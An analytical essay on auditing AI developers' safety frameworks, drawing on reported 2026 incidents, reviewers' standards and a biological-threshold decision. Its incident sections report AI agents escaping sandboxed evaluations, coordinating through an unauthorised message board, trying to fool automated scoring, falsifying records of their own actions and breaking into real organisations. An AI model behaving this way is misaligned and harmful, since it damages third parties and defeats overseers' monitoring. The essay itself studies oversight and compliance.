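Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest example of a control that did not work. Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, had been testing whether Claude models could break into the computers of fictional companies. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and three of them broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents took place in April 2026, but neither company knew the connection was open until late July, when Anthropic searched its records after hearing about OpenAI's incident.

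A reviewer who had visited in June would have found written instructions describing a test without internet access, and staff at both organisations would have sincerely confirmed that description. Interviews could not have uncovered the mistake because everyone shared it.

Reading a sample of the test records would probably have failed too. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent. (Other runs may have had an open connection that the model never misused, and a careful reader might have spotted one of those.)

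A reviewer could have tried to open an ordinary website from one of the test machines, which would have taken minutes. Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped starts with a careful check of every route to the internet, and also includes live monitoring and a more thorough reading of the records. By trying the connection, the reviewer would be repeating the control, as financial auditors do.

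This kind of check covers only the failures that the tester thinks of. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment from which its agents escaped in July. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a piece of supporting software. A tester who tried to open a website from inside the environment would have failed, and might have concluded that it was secure.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

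OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and prevent most of them from communicating with one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20.

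The warnings had begun about six weeks before the break-in, a point that gave Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) its headline. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, through which agents left notes for one another, and reaching the internet without permission.
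- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
- On July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal service. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed the evaluations on July 7.
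- On July 8, the agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Yet staff had noticed it at least twice by then.

This looks like the normalisation of deviance, in which a group sees a warning repeatedly and grows used to it. Agents kept exceeding their limits, nobody outside the company seemed to suffer, and the work continued. Staff also had reason to find the behaviour unremarkable, since people who test hacking skills expect to see hacking, and OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem. But poor communication could explain the same events, because different people may have seen each sign without hearing about the others.

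The published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Vaughan could reconstruct what engineers thought before the Challenger launch because government investigators had collected interviews and a huge number of internal documents. OpenAI has published much less about its staff. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, points out that the company's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning, so readers know what the on-call staff advised on June 27 but not why.

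The incident also showed that a company may not use a safeguard everywhere it could. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its agents' written reasoning. It ran them on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. An outsider who heard that OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning could easily have assumed that the evaluations were covered. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve how well its monitors catch this behaviour.

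### What METR and Redwood could establish

The main outside account of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood. The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the model most responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.

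METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. METR and OpenAI explain the agents' behaviour somewhat differently. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, which is arguably more worrying. OpenAI also discusses the agents' interest in the scoring, so the two accounts differ in emphasis, but readers would not have known about this difference if OpenAI had written the only report.

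METR acknowledged limits on what it could establish. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. It estimated that it had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. It had only one transcript from June 26 to July 6, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

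There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

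A more serious limitation is that METR had agreed not to examine how OpenAI's staff behaved. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and the test itself. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and its plans for preventing another incident. It also limited the period to be examined, but accounts of the dates differ. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as July 7 to July 13. METR gives them as June 26 to July 13, but says that virtually all the transcripts it read were from July 7 or later.

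The warning in late May was therefore outside the agreed dates. The June 27 alert was within them, but none of the seven questions covered the decision to let the evaluation continue. Nearly everything the public knows about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. METR did not see the company's report before publication and did not check it.

METR has also called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on an online posting of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted developers to grant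 "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, can compel companies to provide evidence. An AI investigator with similar powers could ask the on-call staff what they were thinking on June 27, but would still have to judge whether their answers were candid.

### Why staff may not tell a reviewer what happened

The obvious way to learn about skipped steps, late results and powerless reviewers is to interview the people involved, who usually know about them. They may also want to talk. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

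But employees also have reasons to hold back. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. They may also have a lot of money at stake. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the reward. A successful launch could be such a reward if it raises the value of a company in which most employees own shares. An engineer who reports a skipped test could then cost their colleagues money, including friends who had nothing to do with skipping it.

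The law can discourage candour too. If a review shows that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, a court may later treat that as evidence of negligence, so the company's lawyers have a reason to want employees to answer carefully. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may not know what they are allowed to tell an outsider. And if staff have moved sensitive discussions off the record, the reviewer has less written evidence for deciding what to ask in the interviews.

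Reviewers can hold back as well. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR says its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it worried a harsh report might deter companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences changed as a result, and few reviewers disclose such pressure.

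To reduce self-censorship, Homewood and colleagues propose that companies set up anonymous reporting, allow private interviews, protect whistleblowers, and tell staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements permit. Clarifying the agreements probably takes the least effort and is the easiest for a reviewer to check, because the company can do it in writing before the interviews begin. Anonymity is harder to provide. If only four people attended the meeting where managers overruled a tester, the managers will have a good idea who described it. Whistleblower protections may prevent a dismissal, but they don't compensate an employee whose shares lose value.

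Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. These could backfire if the company learns about breaches mainly from the people who would lose the bonus. Rewarding staff for reporting problems, including their own, would be safer, although the company would then have to tolerate some trivial reports.

Another approach is to rely less on what staff remember and more on rules that leave little to their discretion. After the incident, OpenAI adopted such a rule for the most severe alerts from its monitoring system. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A reviewer could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause, or ask the company to trigger a realistic false alert one night and see how staff respond. The drill would help expose a step that staff skip or a responder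 who feels unable to act, without anyone having to inform on a colleague.

Even this rule leaves staff to decide which alerts count as severe and what makes an alert false. On June 27, responders correctly traced the alert to an evaluation that the company was running on purpose. Under the new rule, another team in the same position might pause the evaluation, or it might decide that an alert with a known cause was a false alarm and let the agents continue.

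## What counts as compliance when no agreed standard exists?

A reviewer can have excellent evidence of what a company did and still be unable to say whether it complied. If a developer promises to test its models regularly, and its records show tests in January and October, one reviewer might pass it and another might fail it. More records would not settle the disagreement, because the reviewers agree about the facts but have no shared standard for what counts as "regularly".

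Accountants call this yardstick the criteria. The main international rules on the subject are in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, usually known as ISAE 3000. It covers checks on almost anything except past financial accounts, from carbon emissions to a company's code of conduct. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

- Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions. A count of safety meetings would not help a government decide whether to worry about a model.
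- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. Criteria that ignored internal deployment would be incomplete for anyone worried about loss of control.
- Reliable criteria lead different reviewers to reasonably consistent answers in similar circumstances.
- Neutral criteria do not tilt the result towards one side.
- Understandable criteria give results that readers can follow.

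Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria, and readers must be able to see the criteria used. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that a law or regulation is probably too vague to serve as criteria if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. ICAEW also warns that criteria too weak for a thorough review are too weak for a less thorough one, so a company with a vague framework can't solve the problem by commissioning one.

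Even established standards may need adapting before an assessor can use them. ICAEW does not consider ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard for which Anthropic holds a certificate, suitable for assurance until someone turns it into specific objectives for the company under review. Safety frameworks are newer and looser than ISO/IEC 27001, so they probably need more adapting.

### Which promises a reviewer could check

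The promises in the table below come from three developers' safety frameworks. Those dated 2026 are from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The others are from older frameworks that Homewood and colleagues quote or describe, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

| Promise | Developer | Could a reviewer check it? |
|---|---|---|
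| Publish a report on the risks of its models "every 3-6 months" | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Share the full report with "at least 200" employees | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, from access records |
| Have third parties audit its security controls | OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, at least whether an audit took place |
| Publish an extra analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model | Anthropic, 2026 | Only once someone defines how to measure the difference |
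| Apply risk thresholds that are "speculative and will keep being refined" | OpenAI, 2023 | Only once someone establishes which version applied to each decision |
| Use security measures that it expects "to evolve substantially" | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Only once someone defines what should prompt a change and who decides |
| Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | Anthropic, 2026 | No, because nobody can say how much effort would be too little |
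| Possibly seek outside advice before final decisions (it "may also solicit external expert input") | Anthropic, 2025 | No, because the company keeps its word whether or not it asks anyone |

Even a very short definition can make a vague promise checkable. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with "a large number" of employees and gives a minimum of 200 in brackets, so a reviewer can count the recipients instead of arguing about what "large" means. No similar number would show whether a company had kept the promise of significant effort, since it could log thousands of hours on an investigation that avoided the worrying possibilities.

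The word "may" in the last row is easier to fix. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which state when the company must act. For example, a developer could promise to consult outside experts whenever a model scores within ten percentage points of a threshold. A reviewer could then look up the score and ask for the experts' names.

Some promises that look precise depend on the company's own findings. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and any one of four parties judges the report "significantly redacted." Those parties are the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. A reviewer can check whether anyone made these judgments. But the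 framework does not specify how much deference the company's judgment deserves, so it is unclear whether the reviewer may overrule it.

Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta have defined acceptable risk partly by comparison with what competitors have released. A reviewer checking whether OpenAI had complied would then need to know how dangerous a rival's model was, and the rival has no obligation to help.

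### One promise, three ways to judge it

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a reviewer can judge whether a company complies with its framework. The reviewer can grade each promise as written, break it into controls that the company either has or lacks, or rate the maturity of the process behind it. The choice matters a great deal for a promise such as "We will solicit comprehensive internal feedback on the report," which appears in Anthropic's current policy.

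Two hypothetical companies have made this promise. Company A has a written procedure, which it has followed for its last four reports. It sends the draft to three teams, gives them five working days to reply, tracks how many people do, and passes every comment to the chief executive. This time, a tester objected that one of the biology tests was too easy. The report's writers passed the objection on but never answered it.

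Company B is younger and has no written procedure. For its first report, the head of testing took the draft to three teams, gave them a week, and made sure the authors answered every objection in writing. The chief executive received the whole exchange before deciding.

A reviewer who grades the promise as written would probably pass both companies, since both asked widely for feedback. Grading this way takes little effort, and outsiders can easily match the results to the published framework. But a stricter reviewer could decide that feedback from three teams isn't comprehensive and fail both.

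On the second route, someone first states what the promise is meant to achieve, such as finding weaknesses in the report before the chief executive approves it. They then list controls that serve this objective. Suppose the list has four:

- At least three teams outside the authors' own receive the draft.
- They have at least five working days to comment.
- The authors answer every written objection.
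- The chief executive sees all comments before deciding.

Company B passes all four, and Company A fails the third.

On the third route, the reviewer places the process on a five-level scale. At level 1, the process is informal and inconsistent. At level 2, it is documented and repeatable. Level 3, a common target, requires a fully defined process, consistent execution, and adequate measures of quality. Levels 4 and 5 require continuous improvement based on data and, eventually, performance that independent reviewers judge to be among the best. Company A has a good claim to level 3. Company B fails because it has done the job only once and from scratch, which puts it at level 1.

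| Route | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the promise as written | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Yes/no controls | Fails, because an objection went unanswered | Passes |
| Process maturity, with a target of level 3 | Passes | Fails, because it has no formal process |

The last two results are both valid. The controls show what happened on this occasion, while the maturity rating is a better guide to whether the company will do the same next year. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular risk report should therefore care more about the controls, but a government deciding how closely to watch a company over several years might prefer the maturity rating.

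Whoever writes the list of controls also strongly influences the verdict. If the list had not included answering objections, Company A would have passed. Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a professional firm it hires, to write the list before the review begins, and the reviewer to then test a random set of controls for each objective. A company could therefore honestly obtain a flattering result just by listing what it already does.

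A company can also implement every control on a list without meeting the list's objective. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep the company's safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and meeting after each release. A company could have all five in place and still have a badly outdated safety case if the two monitors and everyone at the meeting had overlooked the same problem.

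Homewood and colleagues still favour controls for the more serious reviews. They suggest a light list for a more ambitious review and a comprehensive one for the fullest. None of their three recommended packages uses maturity ratings. That seems right for a compliance review, which is mainly about what a company has done. Companies and auditors are also used to controls from financial and security audits, and rarely use maturity ratings to judge compliance. But a public statement that a company passed is of little use to readers unless they can see the list, because the statement would be the same whether the controls were demanding or trivial.

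### A yardstick that the company can move

Accounting rules also change, but the companies that have to follow them don't write them, whereas frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them whenever they like. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, and five of them took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Someone reviewing Anthropic's compliance over the twelve months to the end of July 2026 would have had to apply six versions.

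Many of these revisions were minor, and some made the policy stricter. The April 29 version, for instance, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers and to request a review. But a company can also revise a requirement after failing to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short in the policy's first year, and Anthropic (2026) still has the list on its policy page:

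- It completed a round of tests three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed.
- It replaced some of the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first changing the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some of its tests.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

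Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the third by tracking such gaps more systematically, and to the other three at least partly by changing the policy. The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing, so the same delay would no longer have been a breach. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed and worse tests. This may well be true, but a compliance reviewer can't assess it, because deciding whether six months is a sensible interval is part of an adequacy review. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would probably not have known about the delay otherwise.

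Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, was a much larger change. The previous version required Anthropic to pause training any new model that was at least as capable as one needing stronger security, if that security was not yet in place. It defined "comparable or greater" capability using a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A reviewer with access to the training records could have checked whether Anthropic had to pause.

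The current policy ties such delays to what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, it must delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A separate commitment to delay applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. A compliance reviewer would then have to conclude that the company had no duty to delay, however dangerous the model was, though it could still pause for other reasons.

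Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. This reasonably defends the company's candour, but a compliance reviewer still has less to enforce under the new version.

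In 2025, Homewood and colleagues cited Anthropic and G42 as the two companies that had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. In its current, rewritten policy, Anthropic still promises a third-party review of its "main procedural commitments" roughly once a year. The policy does not identify those commitments, indicate whether a review has already taken place, or require Anthropic to publish the results. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether Anthropic keeps this promise.

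The policy gives outsiders more scope to review the company's reasoning. External reviewers of a risk report would receive it almost unredacted and could publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protected confidential information. But Anthropic calls this an experiment and requires it only in the narrow circumstances described above, or when the Trust requests a review, which may be private.

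When a company changes its framework, a reviewer can judge each decision against the version in force that day. Anthropic makes this possible by keeping old versions online with a log of changes. It would also help to list any conduct that passed only because the company had loosened a rule during the review period. Readers could then decide whether the company loosened the rule because it had learned something or just to make compliance easier.

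### Attempts at a common standard

California has gone furthest towards regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they check whether a company's internal controls and processes comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although an audit may help a company limit its legal liability.

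The laws contain much more detail about auditors than about what a developer must do to pass. Each auditor must give the state an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization. But SB 53, the most relevant state law for frontier developers, requires large ones to publish and implement safety frameworks that they write themselves. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would therefore measure the company largely against its own document, including any vague promises in it.

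On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and convene experts to recommend further changes. One idea for the experts to consider was verifying companies' safety filings under standards that a verification organization deems adequate, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Developers would then no longer choose the criteria. But if each organization could approve different standards, two companies with identical practices might receive different verdicts, and developers might look for the most lenient verifier.

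The expert group's recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, avoid this problem by having the state set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the standards would refer to national and international ones, and that the state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. The group also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting developers choose their own.

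These are proposals for legislation, and California's lawmakers do not return until December 7. The published summaries identify who would set the standards but not what the standards would require, such as which tests a developer must run or which results should stop a release. If the state writes those requirements, auditors will have an easier start than they do with a company's framework. Under ISAE 3000, auditors can normally presume that relevant criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised expert body that followed a transparent process, but not if they were designed for a single review.

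The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company looks for suitable evaluators and can't find any. These terms cover tests of models, so they don't help a reviewer judge whether a company followed its own procedures. Homewood and colleagues note that the third draft of the Code recommended that companies assess this themselves.

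The White House commitments of September 2026 cover practices but, as NPR describes them, do not specify which practices the outside auditor or evaluator would examine or what would count as failure. A company could arguably satisfy them by hiring an accounting firm to check a list of controls, or by asking a nonprofit to comment on its safety team's methods.

### Standards for the reviewers

Agreed criteria would still produce inconsistent results if reviewers lacked the skills or independence to apply them. California's registration law deals mainly with independence. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or review anything in which they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible position at the company in the area under review. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for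 at least ten years, which would let someone else check an audit years later.

There is much less agreement on the skills assessors need. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model testing, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law, and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs, how to apply it, and who should certify assessors or accredit their organisations. Some doubted that certification would raise the quality of the work enough. With only 15 interviews, the study can show that these disagreements exist but not how common they are.

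In the meantime, several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for their work and includes questions about conflicts of interest. The standard gives readers a published figure to compare with SecureBio's disclosure about its tests of OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio received four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, though the standard did not get SecureBio any more time.

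More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked for stronger terms in a letter reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They want companies to use evaluators who control their own publications and who disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggest that companies give several groups the same access that internal safety staff have. Like AEF-1, these terms cover how reviewers should work, and a reviewer could meet all of them and still have no agreed basis for passing or failing a company.

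### Is it too early to fix a standard?

The main objection to writing standards now is that nobody knows enough about how to test AI systems. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that adding tools and interacting agents makes the results even less reliable. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also worried that standards constrain assessors in practice. An assessor who has to complete a fixed set of tests may have no time to follow up on something strange.

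Anthropic's experience is probably the best evidence for this view. Its first policy, in 2023, contained unusually specific rules, including the sixfold safety margin and a requirement to devote the equivalent of 1 percent of a model's computing power to drawing out its abilities. Anthropic dropped both after about a year, saying that new research could make specific methods obsolete and that its techniques did not allow confident predictions about the margin. If a legislature had copied the margin rule into law in 2023, developers would have had to certify something they did not know how to measure.

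But this objection applies much more to tests and thresholds than to procedures. Even without a mature science of evaluation, an auditor can check whether the required tests finished before a release, who approved the release, and whether the chief executive saw the objections. ISAE 3000 allows a reviewer to examine only the part of a subject for which suitable criteria exist, although the reviewer may then need to state in the report that it doesn't cover the whole subject. A standard could start with these procedural points and leave the choice of tests open.

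Waiting also leaves companies with standards they wrote themselves and can change at any time. A public body could revise its rules as often as Anthropic does, and at least it would not loosen them for its own benefit.

But the parts of a framework that are easiest to standardise may not be the most important for safety. Of the four shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in 2024, a purely procedural standard would have caught the three-day delay and probably the unapproved change of tasks. The missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities could have mattered more, since weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. To catch this omission, a standard would have to specify which techniques a competent tester should use, and the right list may be different a year later.

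## How far should a reviewer second-guess a developer's risk judgment?

A standard can specify which tests a developer runs and when, but someone still has to decide what the results mean. Safety frameworks leave at least three decisions to judgment: whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the safeguards are strong enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can follow its procedure fully and still get any of these decisions wrong.

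Suppose two committees receive the same test results for the same model. Both read the file, hear objections, record their reasons and vote, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether the model has crossed a threshold. Their records are equally good, so a reviewer who checks only the records would pass both committees, even though one must be wrong.

How much further a reviewer should go depends on how much they should defer to the developer's judgment, which lawyers call the standard of review. Courts and auditors take several approaches, from checking that the steps took place to deciding the whole matter again.

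### The Mythos 5 decision

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these and is available only to a few vetted partners. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the underlying model crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a model crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy one without recruiting any of the world's few leading specialists.

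Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

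The evidence was mixed. Chemistry experts who tested the model found that it made arithmetic errors, produced overly optimistic plans, and struggled to go beyond the published literature without special prompting. The model also gave invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

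With only six teams, the exercise can't show whether specialists kept a small advantage or none. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and only somewhat less often if specialists had a small advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure the gap between the two groups without it.

### Four standards of review

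Under the lightest standard, a reviewer checks only whether the decision-maker followed the required process. US courts apply it when they strike down a government rule, however sensible, because the agency didn't give the public a chance to comment. Accountants do something similar in "agreed-upon procedures", where they carry out a list of checks and report what they found without giving an opinion.

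A second standard is whether the decision was within reason. It comes from the business judgment rule in US company law, under which courts generally leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A decision can meet this standard even if it turns out badly, but it must have had a rational purpose.

Under the "hard look" standard in US administrative law, a court checks whether the decision-maker dealt with the evidence on both sides. The best-known case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, mainly because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, partly because it had not considered simply requiring airbags. The Court sent the question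 back to the agency, which had to give better reasons or change its decision. It did not decide for itself whether cars should have airbags.

Under the most demanding standard, which lawyers call *de novo* review, the reviewer decides the matter from scratch. Appeals courts review questions of law this way, giving no weight to the lower court's answer.

For the Mythos 5 decision, the four standards would require quite different evidence:

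| Standard | Evidence the reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| Process followed | Dated test results, the internal feedback, and the final determination by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Within reason | What the officer read before deciding, any personal stake in the outcome, and a short explanation |
| Hard look | All results, including unpublished and unfavourable ones, any written dissent, and the reasoning that connects the results to the conclusion |
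| Fresh decision | The model without its safeguards, the raw records of the trials, independent biologists and chemists, and time to run new tests |

Anthropic's decision would probably pass the first two standards, if the records exist. But the opposite decision would probably have passed them too, since Anthropic found the question close. A reviewer can use these standards to catch a careless or indefensible decision, but can learn little from them about whether a company decided a close question correctly.

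A reviewer taking a hard look would ask more questions, including whether replacing world-class experts in a few areas, which Anthropic says the model might do, is enough to cross CB-2. That depends on which areas they are and what else a team would lack, since a team that already has most of the skills it needs may be missing only one specialist. Anthropic may have a good answer, perhaps one it can't safely publish, and the reviewer would need to see it.

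Another question is why Anthropic treated uncertainty differently at two thresholds. CB-1, the lower threshold, covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. Anthropic was also uncertain about CB-2, the higher threshold, but treated the model as if it had not crossed it.

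Anthropic's partial defence is that it added safeguards anyway. In a later post, it says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If a company takes the precautions that a threshold would require, it matters less which side of the threshold the model is on. But filters on a public product do not help if someone steals the model's weights, and Anthropic thought a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected capabilities. A reviewer would therefore want to know whether a different answer on CB-2 would have led to stronger security.

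A reviewer who answered the question afresh might disagree with Anthropic. That would not prove Anthropic wrong, because the reviewer would also be making a close call, and would first have to decide what it means for a model to substitute for an expert. But readers would learn that two competent groups had reached different answers, which they could not learn from a review of the records.

### How auditors test an estimate

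Auditors regularly face judgments of this kind. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much of the money it has lent will never come back, and nobody knows the true figure when the bank publishes its accounts. The international standard on such estimates, ISA 540, gives auditors three approaches, of which they must use at least one:

- They can test how managers made the estimate, by examining the method, the assumptions and the data.
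- They can develop their own figure or range and compare it with the managers' figure.
- They can look at what has happened since, up to the date of the audit report, such as whether a large borrower has paid.

Anthropic ran its expert trials for Mythos 5 on an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed. It expected this version to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities to the finished model, but did not compare them directly. One chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. To test the method, a reviewer could ask Anthropic to compare the two versions, and could calculate how large an effect a ten-person trial was able to detect.

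A reviewer could build an independent range by giving outside experts the raw results before they saw Anthropic's conclusion. Each expert would estimate the chance that the model meets the definition of CB-2. Suppose their answers ran from 25 to 60 percent. An auditor who estimates a bank's losses at £80 million to £100 million can accept the bank's figure of £85 million because it falls within that range. But the model either meets the CB-2 definition or doesn't, so the reviewer would have to report that the evidence did not settle the question. Readers could then ask whether the company should have had the benefit of the doubt.

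Later events would help a reviewer much less here than they do with bank loans. A reviewer might think there is a 40 percent chance that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold. Few groups would attempt a novel attack, and preparing one takes time, so the chance of seeing one within six months might be 2 percent if the model had crossed the threshold and 1 percent if it had not. After six months without such an attack, the reviewer's estimate would fall only to 39.8 percent. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty. That judgment is a weak check on the June decision because the same company was applying the same definition.

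Under ISA 540, auditors also compare a company's past estimates with what happened, without blaming managers for what they could not have known, and watch for bias across judgments that each look reasonable. A reviewer could do the same with a developer's threshold decisions. One borderline decision in the developer's favour means little, but a long series of them would be a reason to examine the next one more closely.

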